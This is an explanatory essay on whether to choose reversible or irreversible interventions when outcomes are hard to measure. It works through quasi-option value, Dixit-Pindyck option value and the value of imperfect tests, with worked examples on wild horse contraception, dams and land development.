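# Choosing between irreversible and reversible interventions when outcomes are hard to measure

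## What makes an intervention reversible and an outcome hard to measure

A person or agency that wants to change something can sometimes choose between a step with permanent effects and a milder step that it can stop. For example, managers of wild horses in the western United States who want fewer foals can dart a mare with a contraceptive vaccine or have a surgeon sterilise her. The vaccine generally works for one to two years, according to the Bureau of Land Management (2021), the federal agency in charge of most of these herds, and after that the mare needs a booster every year. Sterilisation takes one operation, and nobody has to find the mare again. The National Academies' *Methods and Effects of Fertility Management* covers both approaches, calling them reversible contraception and permanent sterilisation.

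The usual advice, to start with the dart and operate only if the results are good, depends on being able to tell whether they are. Suppose the managers can't, because the herd is hard to count and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a wild horse is better off. Is being able to stop still worth a trip into the hills every year, or would the managers do better to operate from the start?

### Reversibility and persistence

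Nobody can undo an action completely, because even a thorough clean-up leaves the world slightly different than if nobody had acted. Eckerström Liedholm (2019) therefore treats reversibility as a quantity, the fraction of an intervention's effect that one should reverse after a bad outcome to maximize the reversal's expected utility. This definition comes from *Persistence and reversibility*, a report for the research group Wild Animal Initiative. Expected utility, or expected value, is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 60% chance of 10 units of good and a 40% chance of 5 units of harm have an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 units.

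His example is a river. Somebody dams it to make wetland, regrets it, and takes the dam down. Ninety-five per cent of the flooded land drains at once. The last 5% lies too low to drain and stays under water as small ponds, unless someone brings in heavy machinery to dig canals. If the money for the canals would do more good elsewhere, the right course is to leave the ponds alone, and the dam was 95% reversible. Written out, the value of the reversal is

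EU = the maximum over *r* of [ *r* × *V* − *C*(*r*) × *E* ]

where *r* is the fraction reversed, *V* the value of a complete reversal, *C*(*r*) the cost of getting as far as *r*, and *E* the good that each unit of money would do in its next best use.

Invented figures can illustrate the rule. Suppose complete drainage is worth 100 units of good, removing the dam costs $10,000, digging the canals costs another $30,000, and the next best project produces one unit per $1,000. Removing the dam gains 95 units and forgoes the 10 that the money could have produced elsewhere. Digging the canals gains 5 and forgoes 30, so reversal should stop before the canals. Complete reversal still has a net gain of 60 units, so a planner who asked only whether it was worth its price would miss that stopping at 95% has a net gain of 85.

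The answer also depends on things unrelated to the river. If the next best project produced only one unit per $10,000, choosing the canals would mean giving up 3 units to gain 5, and the same dam would count as fully reversible. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, avoid this by defining reversibility as the inverse of the direct cost of returning to the earlier state. They observe that anyone can dye a white cloth black, but making it white again takes much more work. Their measure is simpler, but it counts the full cost of restoring the earlier state, so on the figures above, ponds that nobody needs to drain would make the dam look four times as hard to reverse. A looser definition is enough for most decisions. An intervention is reversible if people can largely undo its effects at a cost worth paying, and irreversible if they can't undo them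 or nobody would pay what it costs. Most cases lie somewhere between.

Restoring the state before an intervention is not always the right aim. That state was probably not the best one available, as Eckerström Liedholm concedes, and a bad result may be a reason to try a different one. He uses reversibility as a proxy for how easily people can change a system at all, but says the link between the two is mainly conjecture.

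Persistence is a separate quantity that measures how long an action's counterfactual effects are expected to last, meaning its effects compared with what would have happened anyway. If someone plants a forest in a field where trees would have established themselves 25 years later, the planting has a persistence of 25 years. Filling a bird feeder every month for a decade has low persistence, because each filling lasts only a short while and the benefit ends when the filling stops. Yearly darting has low persistence for the same reason.

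If the chance of an effect ending stays constant over time, the effect decays exponentially, and its total is the initial yearly effect multiplied by its mean lifetime. An effect that starts at 10 units a year and has a mean lifetime of five years adds up to 50 units. Economists usually also discount later benefits, giving them less weight the further off they are, which reduces the advantage of a long-lasting effect. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 100 units that arrive in ten years count as about 74 today.

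An irreversible intervention does not always have a persistent effect. Surgery ends a mare's fertility for good, but she will die and the herd can go on breeding, so the effect on herd size fades unless managers keep operating on new mares. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes reversible effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from those that last until someone works to remove them. Pigeons that eat the contraceptive nicarbazin are an example of the first kind, since they start breeding again a few days after treatment stops, according to Eckerström Liedholm in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, a talk on the same work. A dam is an example of the second kind because it stays until someone takes it down.

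In practice, persistence and reversibility tend to conflict, since whatever makes an effect last also tends to make it hard to remove. Where one must choose, Wild Animal Initiative's *Long-term design considerations for wild animal welfare interventions* (2019) favours the reversible option. An ideal intervention would have effects that survive natural processes but that people could deliberately reverse, though such interventions seem to be rare.

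### What exactly cannot be undone, and by whom

People who call a decision irreversible may mean that the money can't be recovered, that the physical change is permanent, or that harm has already happened. A decision is often irreversible in one of these senses but not in another.

*Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines irreversibility in terms of money. It counts a decision as irreversible if it commits resources or creates costs that nobody can later recover. A standard example is a fishing fleet, because boats built for one purpose are worth little once the fish have gone. Physical changes are separate from this and can be reversible to different degrees. If farmers clear a primary forest and later let a secondary forest grow on the land, the new forest may look much like the old one, but its ecology will differ.

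Harm done before a reversal is the easiest of these to overlook. Draining the valley does not bring back the animals that drowned when it flooded. Eckerström Liedholm's equation has no separate term for such harm but includes it through *V*. A reversal in year ten can prevent only later harm, so the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the less correcting it achieves. If a vaccine does 2 units of harm a year and eight years pass before anyone notices, the loss by then is 16 units, however quickly the vaccine wears off afterwards.

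Avoiding one kind of irreversibility can increase another. According to the OECD chapter, postponing controls on global warming may avoid spending money that can't be recovered on measures that turn out to be unnecessary. Meanwhile, the planet warms and the damage grows. A rule to avoid irreversible steps is therefore not enough to decide whether to wait.

Reversibility also depends on who would reverse the intervention and what means they have. The owner of a dam can remove it, but a village downstream that loses its water may have no way to, so for the villagers the dam is close to permanent. Eckerström Liedholm extends this to future changes, some of which will become reversible only if people invent the tools, and even then somebody else may control them. People who care about wild animals, for example, could be a minority with little say over nature, even if humanity as a whole had become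 far more capable. The power to reverse a change can also end up with people who have worse values and would use it to undo something good.

Human extinction could remove the means of reversing a change altogether. He cites a 2008 survey in which the estimated chance of human extinction within a century was as high as 19%, and argues that a figure of around 2% would still be worth taking into account. If nobody is left to reverse a change, its reversibility has no value, and a good effect that lasts without human help becomes more attractive. But a bad effect would last too, so the argument favours persistence only for interventions that one already has decent grounds to think beneficial.

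### Why outcomes are hard to measure

Someone with the power to reverse an intervention still needs a reason to use it. Schubert and Garfinkel note that the option of reversing a strategy is useless if there is no way to learn more about how valuable the strategy is. Eckerström Liedholm calculates the value of information as the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the expected gain from reversing it. This assumes that the bad outcome will be noticed, and there are at least four reasons why it might not be.

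The first is that the subject may be hidden. A true census of a wildlife population is seldom possible, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Counting America’s Wild Horses and Burros*, which describes herds scattered over nearly 32 million acres and surveyed mostly from aircraft. Even horses, which are large and live in open country, are hard to count. Wild animals' welfare is harder to observe than their number, so researchers use stand-ins. One approach that Eckerström Liedholm describes treats the death rate at each age as a sign of how well life is going at that age. If half the animals in an age group die, life was probably not going well for them. That is a reasonable guess, but it adds a second source of error, since an intervention could improve the stand-in without making the animals any happier.

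Effects can also be slow to appear. A mare already pregnant when vaccinated carries her foal to term, so the Bureau of Land Management's *Effects of Fertility Control Vaccines on Wild Horses* gives the efficacy of a pellet form of the vaccine as zero in the first year, roughly 30–75% in the second and 20–50% in the third. A manager who judged by the first foaling season would conclude that the vaccine had failed. Whole herds take longer still to respond. On Assateague Island, a National Park Service team began vaccinating in 1988, and population growth began to stabilise by 1994. The U.S. Geological Survey warns that after about four years of annual boosters, the infertility may be more likely to become permanent. A trial long enough to show an effect on the herd may therefore make the vaccine's effects less reversible.

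Natural variation also makes outcomes hard to measure. Many wild horse populations grow by 18–25% a year, so two untreated herds of 200 animals could differ by 14 horses after a single year. A treatment that lowered growth by three percentage points would change a herd's count by 6. Even perfect counts of two herds after one year would not be enough to detect that effect.

The fourth difficulty is the lack of an untreated comparison. To show that a vaccine halved the number of foals, researchers need to know how many would have been born without it. The Bureau of Land Management figures compare treated mares with untreated ones, which works well enough for foaling but much less well for welfare. Eckerström Liedholm, Hecht and Elliott argue in *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* that the benefits should reach animals that never received the drug, because a smaller population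 leaves more food and other resources for each animal. A study that compared vaccinated mares with their herd-mates would miss that benefit because both groups receive it. Effects on other species raise the same problem on a larger scale, which is why Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* asks for data on all the other animals in the system. For a dammed river there may be no comparison at all, since nobody can observe the same valley with and without the dam at the same time.

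These difficulties need different remedies. Counting more herds helps with natural variation, and waiting longer helps with slow effects, though a bad intervention does harm in the meantime. Neither helps when there is nothing to compare the results with, and counting more herds doesn't improve a poor measure of welfare.

### Three terms for judging a test

The prior probability is the probability, judged before any test, that an intervention is beneficial. If six out of ten comparable programmes have helped, 0.6 is a sensible starting estimate. If nobody has measured the earlier programmes properly, the prior is partly a guess, and the weaker the test, the more the decision depends on the prior.

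Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. If a vaccine reduces foaling and 30 out of 100 identical trials would detect the reduction, each trial has a power of 30%. The other 70 would not detect it, and a careless reader would take that as evidence that the vaccine had failed. Hidden subjects, large natural variation, and ending a trial before a slow effect appears all reduce power.

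The false-positive rate is the probability that a test shows an effect when there is none. If a useless vaccine went through the same 100 trials and 5 of them showed a reduction, the rate would be 5%. Researchers often design their tests to keep the rate near 5%, but that figure accounts only for chance error. If managers vaccinate a herd just before a drought and have no untreated herd for comparison, the drought alone may reduce the number of foals. The test will then show a false effect of the vaccine far more often than 5 times in 100.

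## The value of waiting to learn before an irreversible step

A government that owns a wild valley can clear it for farming this year, or wait and decide again next year. Clearing is permanent, but waiting keeps both choices open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that a planner who expects to learn more about the valley should be slower to clear it than one who does not. Henry (1974) made the same case.

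Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set the argument out as a model with two periods. Development is permanent. The planner knows what it would bring in the first period but not in the second. Benefits also rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is all or nothing: if clearing one hectare is worthwhile, so is clearing the rest. The planner then either learns the true second-period benefits before the second decision or learns nothing. Leaving the valley alone for now has a different value in each case:

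with learning: the average, over all possible states of the world, of the better choice in each state

without learning: the better of the two choices' averages

Choosing after learning more gives an average result at least as good as choosing beforehand, so the prospect of learning can raise but never lower the value of leaving the valley alone. It does not change the value of clearing today, because after clearing there is nothing left to decide. The argument uses expected values throughout, so it does not require the planner to dislike risk.

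### A worked example

In this invented example, an irreversible step gains 100 units with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 100. Waiting a year multiplies all values by 0.95, but by then the planner knows for certain whether the step would help. Never taking the step is worth 0.

Acting now: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40

Waiting a year without learning: 0.95 × 40 = 38

Waiting a year and learning: 0.95 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0) = 66.5

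The zero in the last line is the result when the news is bad and the planner leaves things as they are. Waiting is the best choice here, even though acting at once has a good expected value. If the planner could undo the step with little loss as soon as the bad news came, most of the advantage of waiting would disappear.

Waiting and learning is worth 28.5 more than waiting without learning, but only 26.5 more than acting now. The difference of 2 is the loss from a year's delay when nobody learns anything from it. Economists have used the term quasi-option value for both figures. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing with learning minus the value of postponing without, which gives 28.5. This equals the loss the planner expects to avoid, 0.95 × 0.3 × 100. The OECD chapter instead compares waiting with the better of developing now and preserving for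 ever, which gives 26.5. This section uses Traeger's definition, so 28.5 is the quasi-option value and 26.5 is the net gain from waiting.

Confusing the two can lead to the wrong decision. A planner who compared the 40 from acting now with a quasi-option value of 28.5 would go ahead, and would give up 26.5 units by doing so. Traeger's rule adds the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act next year without having learned anything, compared with never acting. Here that is 38, so the planner should act now only if doing so is worth more than 28.5 + 38 = 66.5. Because it is worth only 40, the planner should wait.

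Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, also discusses using the same figure as a "shadow tax" on development. Suppose a planner ignores the prospect of learning and compares 40 with 38. Charging 28.5 for acting now reduces the 40 to 11.5, so the planner correctly waits. A planner who has already calculated the 66.5 doesn't need the tax, and adding it would count the benefit of learning twice. For this reason, Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, agree with a critic that quasi-option value results from a properly structured analysis and is not an input to it.

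### The comparison with Dixit and Pindyck

Economists who study business investment arrived at a similar idea by treating a project as a financial option, a right to buy something later that the holder need not use. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made this approach widely known. In Traeger's notation, their option value is the best result available when the investor can act now or later and will learn in between, minus the best result available when the choice is now or never. In the example this is

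max(40, 66.5) − max(40, 0) = 26.5

so it matches the net gain from waiting.

Dixit and Pindyck's own example is a factory that makes one widget a year. It costs 1,600 to build, which the investor cannot recover. A widget sells for 200 today, and next year the price will move to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) puts the value of building now at 600, of building next year regardless of the price at 545, and of waiting to see the price before deciding at 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 173 (773 minus 600), and the quasi-option value is 227 (773 minus 545, before rounding). The difference between the two values, about 55, is again the cost of delay without learning.

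Traeger considers the Dixit-Pindyck value a simpler decision rule, because a planner who finds it positive should wait. Quasi-option value and simple option value together show more about the trade-off, but the finance paper finds quasi-option value of only limited use in applied work. That may be right for a company that will be able to look up next year's price. When outcomes are hard to measure, it helps to keep the two values separate, because a poor test reduces the 28.5 but doesn't change the 2 units lost by waiting.

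The value of waiting also depends on the prior probability. Keeping the other invented figures the same and changing only the probability that the step helps gives these results:

| Probability that the step helps | Acting now | Waiting without learning | Waiting and learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −40 | 0 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
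| 0.70 | 40 | 38 | 66.5 | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 76 | 85.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.97 | 94 | 89.3 | 92.15 | 2.85 | 0 |

Quasi-option value is highest at even odds, when the planner is most uncertain, and falls towards zero as the planner becomes sure of either success or failure. In the top two rows, the step is not worth taking without further knowledge, so the whole value of postponing comes from learning and the two measures are equal. Acting now is better only when the probability of success exceeds about 95%. This threshold is high because the calculation assumes that waiting one year resolves all the uncertainty.

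Whether to wait also depends on how much value is lost by delaying. At a probability of 0.7, acting now is better only if waiting a year reduces all values by more than about 43%. In one of Traeger's examples, where a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing with equal probability, the threshold is one third.

### Quasi-option value and the value of information

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information, which is the best expected result with learning minus the best without it. Quasi-option value assumes that the planner has waited, whereas the value of information leaves the planner free to choose both with and without learning. The paper also showed that one bounds the other, and Fisher and Hanemann explain that the value of information is the lower bound.

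The bottom row of the table is the clearest example of why a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. At a probability of 0.97, the planner acts at once with or without the prospect of learning, so information that arrives next year is worth nothing. Quasi-option value is still 2.85, because a planner who did wait would benefit a little from the information.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) disputes Hanemann's bound with the counterexample of a project that would lose money today but that investors expect to be profitable later. Suppose, with invented figures, that acting now would lose 10 units, acting next year without learning would gain 20, and acting next year with learning would gain 30. Quasi-option value is 10. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 30, since an investor facing a now-or-never choice would stay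 out and get nothing. The paper equates Hanemann's value of information with the Dixit-Pindyck value, and on that reading the bound fails because 30 exceeds the quasi-option value. But Fisher and Hanemann's definition also lets the uninformed planner act next year, so the value of information is 30 − 20 = 10 and the bound holds. The disagreement seems to be about whether the uninformed planner may act next year.

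### How large it is in practice

Few people have tried to estimate quasi-option value for a real decision. Fisher and Hanemann worked through a case in the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a deliberate search had found a perennial wild relative of maize in a remote mountain range. A perennial crop would spare farmers the yearly cost of replanting. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) put the possible saving in the United States at about $4 billion a year but called the figure highly conjectural.

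For the land where the plant grew, Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preservation would bring any benefit of this kind and a 90% chance that development would pay. The expected future benefit was $3.1 billion from development and $0.76 billion from preservation. Even so, the option value was $328 million, so the land should stay wild unless the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. Fisher and Hanemann chose many of the inputs themselves and described the example as partly hypothetical, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of the land's option value.

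The other estimates of the value of waiting differ. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than conventional questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues asked people at Clear Lake in Iowa what they would pay for cleaner water now, and what they would pay if they could put off the choice for a year and learn more. The cost of committing early was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay. The study surveyed only 158 people, and it measured how much they said they wanted to wait, which may differ from how much they would have learned.

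### When only acting brings the information

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits a valley whose plants may have medical uses, since botanists can study them without clearing the land, but it fits some other decisions poorly. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. Managers who want to know how surgery affects wild mares may likewise have to operate on some.

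If acting is the only way to learn, waiting has no quasi-option value. In the worked example the planner would compare 40 with 38 and act. But the planner may not need to act everywhere. Suppose that taking the step on 1% of the land would reveal by next year whether it helps on the rest. This is worth

0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 66.5 = 66.2

which is almost as much as learning without acting at all. If half the land were necessary, the value would drop to 53.25. The case for a small irreversible trial therefore depends on how much information the first hectare yields and how much more comes from the hundredth. Fisher and Hanemann criticise an earlier model on this point, because it assumed that any development, however little, would reveal everything.

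Graham-Tomasi points out that the prospect of learning should not affect a choice if the planner cannot find out that it was a mistake. In the example, the planner loses 2 units by waiting a year and learning nothing. In practice, tests usually give the right answer only some of the time, which puts them between learning nothing and perfect information.

### When inaction is irreversible too

Doing nothing can also remove choices, though it has not in the cases so far. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a polluted lake. Nutrients from sewage feed algae, which sink when they die, so the nutrients recycle through the lake long after the sewage stops. Trout may not return even when the water is almost as clean as before, because other fish have taken their place. If the town stops the pollution early enough, the trout may recover,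 perhaps only after many years, but nobody knows exactly where the point of no return is.

In such a case, the prospect of learning can be a reason to act sooner. Suppose that keeping sewage out of the lake this year costs 10 units, and that otherwise the trout die out for good. Next year the town will learn whether people value the trout at 100 units, which has a probability of 0.3, or at nothing. Protecting them permanently will then cost another 40. For simplicity, assume that a year's delay does not reduce any of these values.

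If the town expected to learn nothing more, it would value permanent protection at 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 and let the trout disappear. But if it expects to learn whether the trout are valuable before choosing next year, it will pay the 40 only if they are, so that choice is worth 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18. Keeping the choice open costs only 10, so the town should start protecting the lake now. The mathematics is the same as for the valley, except that here the reversible option is to act.

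The cost of protection may itself be sunk. Suppose the only way to save the trout is to build a treatment plant this year for 50 units, with no resale value and no running costs. If the town builds it and learns next year that nobody values the trout, it cannot recover the money. If it does not build, the trout will be gone. Either way, the town has nothing left to decide next year, so learning has no value and the town should use ordinary expected value. The expected value of building is 0.3 × 100 − 50 = −20, so the town should not build. If the probability that people value the trout were 0.6, the expected value would be 10 and the town should build.

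Most real decisions fall between these cases. Fisher and Hanemann's general formula is the value of later information if the planner acts now, minus its value if the planner does not. If the difference is positive, learning strengthens the case for acting. In climate policy, where both controls and delay can have irreversible costs, the sign of the difference depends on how much of each cost the planner could still avoid after learning more. According to the OECD chapter, nobody has reliable probabilities for some climate outcomes, though waiting could help improve them.

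Doing nothing may also let other people do the damage. Fisher and Krutilla cite estimates from the early 1980s that people were clearing 1–2% of the world's tropical moist forest each year, largely for subsistence farming and firewood. At that rate, 10–18% of the forest would be gone by the end of a ten-year study of which forests to protect. An agency would therefore have to pay for protection during the study to keep all of those forests available to protect afterward.

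### When learning favours a larger first step

Arrow and Fisher's result applies to all-or-nothing choices. When a planner can develop any share of the land, or a company can build a factory of any size, the prospect of learning more sometimes justifies a larger commitment now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews Epstein's (1980) condition for telling which way the effect goes. The condition depends on how the benefit of a slightly larger first step varies with the planner's later beliefs. If that relationship is convex (curves upwards), the best first step is at least as large with better information as without it, and if it is concave (curves downwards), the best first step is no larger.

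In one of Epstein's examples, a company has to buy its machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price means the company should buy fewer machines. If each machine needs its own workers, that prospect can mean it should buy more.

An irreversible purchase can be worthwhile because it lets a company use information that arrives later. Suppose a company must buy machines this year or not at all, and each costs 10 units. With workers, a machine will earn 30 units after wages if the product's price is high and lose 15 if it is low, and both prices are equally likely. If the company must hire before it learns the price, it expects 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 units per machine, which is less than the machine costs, so it should buy none. If it learns the price before hiring, it can leave the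 machines idle when the price is low. It then expects 0.5 × 30 = 15 units per machine, so buying is worthwhile.

Epstein concluded that the usual effect fails for a broad class of problems in which the first choice directly affects later benefits. Narain and colleagues disagree, partly because they define flexibility differently. Economists had usually assumed that a smaller first step is more flexible, but a company with no machines has little use for the freedom to hire. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect holds even for cases like Epstein's if the test is whether learning moves the first choice closer to the one that leaves the most room for later decisions. They also argue that two conditions other economists later presented as necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so a problem can violate them and still favour caution. They think the remaining exceptions are special and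 probably unimportant in practice.

Some exceptions remain under the broader definition. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. It holds whenever a more flexible first choice makes later information more valuable. The more flexible choice is to leave the valley wild or, in the case of the lake, to keep the sewage out.

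## What a cheap test is worth when it can miss the effect

In the worked example, waiting was worth 66.5 units because the planner would know for certain after a year whether the step helps. Field trials rarely give that certainty. Suppose instead that after a year the planner has only the result of a test that costs 5 units and has a power of *s* and a false-positive rate of *f*. As before, the step gains 100 units with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 100, and a year's delay multiplies the gain or loss by 0.95.

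A planner who acts only on a positive result gains 70*s* on average from the cases where the step helps, because the test misses some of them. The cases where it does harm cost 30*f* on average, because the test lets some of them through. The whole plan is worth

−5 + 0.95 × (70*s* − 30*f*)

With a power of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, this comes to 53.4, compared with 40 for acting now, so the planner should test first.

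If the test instead has a power of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, there is a 35% chance that the step is helpful and the result is negative (0.7 × 0.5), and a 21% chance that the step is harmful and the result is negative (0.3 × 0.7). After a negative result, the step therefore still has a 62.5% chance of helping (0.35 ÷ 0.56), and acting still has a positive expected value. The planner would act whatever the result, so the test is wasted. Testing first is worth 0.95 × 40 − 5 = 33 units, which is 7 less than acting at once.

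A test can change the decision only if a negative result would stop the planner, which requires 70 × (1 − *s*) to be less than 30 × (1 − *f*). With a false-positive rate of 0.05, power has to exceed 59%. To repay its cost and the year's delay as well, it has to reach about 70%:

| Power | Chance that the step helps after a negative result | Value of acting only on a positive result | Value of the best plan that includes the test |
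|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63.2% | 13.5 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 26.8 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 49.6% | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| 0.7 | 42.4% | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 0.8 | 32.9% | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| 0.9 | 19.7% | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 60.1 | 60.1 |

Between 59% and 70%, the test result is worth following if a planner already has it, but not worth paying for.

Power matters more than the false-positive rate here because the step probably helps. Raising power by five percentage points adds 3.3 units, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to zero adds only 1.4. At a power of 0.9, the test would still be worth running with a false-positive rate of 50%. Researchers who demand strong evidence to keep false positives at 5% may be giving up power that would be more useful to the planner than the low false-positive rate.

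A test that is useless at one prior probability can be worth running at another. The planner above gains nothing from a test with a power of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. A more sceptical planner, who gives the step only a 30% chance of helping, would leave things as they are without a test and get 0. Testing first and acting on a positive result is worth −5 + 0.95 × (15 − 3.5) = 5.9, so the sceptic should run the test. A positive result raises the sceptic's probability from 30% to 81%, because a harmful step seldom produces one. A negative result is weak evidence because the test misses half of all real effects, so it wouldn't stop an optimistic planner from acting.

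### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Repeating a weak test may be worthwhile even if running it once is worthless. Suppose the optimistic planner runs the same test (power 0.5, false-positive rate 0.05) several times in the year and acts if any run is positive. Before testing costs, the first run adds nothing to the 38 units from acting a year late, the second adds 9.1, the third 7.0 and the fourth 2.9. If each run cost 4 units, a plan with one run would be worth 34 units and a plan with three would be worth 42.1, so the planner should buy either three runs or none.

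Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. If a drought reduces the number of foals in every trial herd, every run has the same error, and three runs are hardly better than one.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave the general version of the argument, which is that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has no marginal value. One condition is that this information shifts the planner's beliefs only slightly, whatever the result. Another is that a slight shift in belief changes the best choice only slightly or not at all.

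In an all-or-nothing choice, both conditions usually hold. If a weak signal moves the probability of success from 70% to either 68% or 72%, the signal is worth nothing because the planner acts in both cases.

A weak signal has a little value when the planner can choose the size of the step. Suppose that taking a share *a* of the full step also subtracts 50*a*² units from the payoff, a loss that grows faster than the step itself. At a 70% chance of success, the best share is 40%, which has an expected value of 8 units. Ignoring delay, adjusting the share to a signal that is right 55% of the time, whether or not the step helps, adds 0.35 units. A signal that is right 60% of the time adds 1.42 units, about four times as much for twice the improvement over a coin toss. If every five points of accuracy above 50% cost 0.5 units, the 55% signal would lose 0.15 units on net and the 60% signal would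 gain 0.42.

The result doesn't hold for a planner who is exactly undecided. At even odds in the all-or-nothing choice, acting and not acting are both worth 0, so any signal that shifts the odds is useful. Before subtracting the cost of the test and any loss from delay, a signal that is right 51% of the time is worth 1 unit, and one that is right 52% of the time is worth 2.

It also fails when the information is rare but decisive. Suppose a test never gives a negative result for a helpful step but detects only 10% of harmful ones. The planner usually learns almost nothing, but a negative result shows that the step is harmful and lets the planner avoid a loss of 100. Before cost and delay, the test adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 units, and a version that detected only 1% of harmful steps would add 0.3. So when an intervention is likely to help and the planner can do only a little monitoring, looking for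 an uncommon but unmistakable sign of harm may be worth more than a small, noisy study of the average effect.

### Studying first or keeping a right of return

A planner can also keep studying until the evidence is good enough, or choose early and reverse the choice if it turns out badly. Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025) model both options in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*. In their model, a buyer chooses between an established product of known value and a new one whose value is either high or low. Before choosing, she can pay to watch a noisy stream of evidence, such as customer reviews.

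If the purchase is final, the best plan has two cut-offs. The buyer takes the known product if her belief that the new one is good falls below the lower cut-off, buys the new one if her belief rises above the upper cut-off, and keeps studying in between. The noisier the evidence, the closer together the cut-offs are. As the noise increases without limit, both approach the belief at which the two products have the same expected value, and the buyer picks whichever looks better at the start.

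Xu and colleagues then let her pay a fee to exchange the new product for the old one. Using the new product also gives her better evidence than the reviews did. With this right of return, she studies less before the first choice because she can do some of the learning afterwards. In a numerical example, the range of beliefs in which she studies shrinks to nothing as the fee approaches zero, because she can try the new product and return it if it disappoints.

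A higher fee raises both cut-offs, so the buyer needs more favourable evidence before she will try the new product and gives up on it sooner. Xu and colleagues proved this for evidence that arrives suddenly and reveals the whole truth. For evidence that accumulates gradually, they proved it only in the limiting case where using the product reveals the truth immediately, and relied on numerical examples for the other cases.

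The case of sudden revelation has a simple formula that shows how the right of return depends on measurement. The right works as if it raised the low value of the new product from *l* to

*l*′ = [ *ρ* × *l* + *λ* × (*μ* − *R*) ] ÷ (*ρ* + *λ*)

where *ρ* is the discount rate, *λ* the yearly rate at which use reveals the truth, *μ* the value of the known product and *R* the fee. Suppose that the new product is worth either 9 or 1, the known one is worth 5, the fee is 1 and the discount rate is 5%. If the truth emerges at a rate of 20% a year, *l*′ is 3.4. A buyer who had to choose without any study should then try the new product if she gave it more than a 29% chance of being good. Without the right of return, she would need 50%. But if the truth emerges at only 1.25% a year, *l*′ is 1.6 and she needs 46%. The fee is the same in both cases, yet most of the benefit of being able to return the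 product has gone.

This qualifies the usual advice for the wild horses. Being able to stop darting gives managers a good reason to do less research beforehand if they will soon see what the vaccine does. If they won't, they have more reason to do the research first. The model may even overstate the value of a right of return in the field, because Xu and colleagues assume that evidence after the purchase is free, while following a herd for years costs money.

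### Learning by acting on a part

Some evidence comes only from acting, as when an oil company has to drill. Earlier economists had shown that if development is the only source of information, it is best to develop at least a little now. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, consider a planner who might learn the answer by waiting and whose chance of learning it rises with the amount developed. They define the testing value as the expected value of the best plan when the planner can learn both ways, minus that of the best plan when the planner can learn only by waiting.

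In an invented example, a planner can keep land wild for a first period at a cost of 30 units. In the second period, wild land will be worth either 100 or −150, with equal probability, and developed land will be worth 0. Botanists have a 50% chance of finding out which value is right by then. Without their answer, the planner would develop whatever land was left. If development brings no information, keeping all the land wild is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 30 = −5, so the planner develops all of it in the first period.

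If developing the land also raises the chance of an answer, by half a percentage point for each 1% developed, the best plan is to develop 60%, which brings the chance to 80%. The 40% still wild is worth 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 30) = 4 units, which is the testing value. The planner develops less land because developing it can help provide an answer.

Testing can also lead a planner to develop land that would otherwise be left alone. If keeping the land wild cost 10 units instead of 30, a planner who could learn only from the botanists would leave all of it alone. A planner who could also learn from development would do best to develop 20% of it, and the chance to test would be worth 1 unit. According to Attanasi and Montesano, testing tends to protect land when waiting costs a lot and to use some up when waiting costs little.

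They also found that the two sources of information make each other more valuable, so research that does no damage can make a destructive test more worthwhile. If the botanists' chance of success fell from 50% to 30% in the first case, the testing value would fall from 4 units to 1, because the planner would have to develop 80% of the land, leaving less on which to use the answer.

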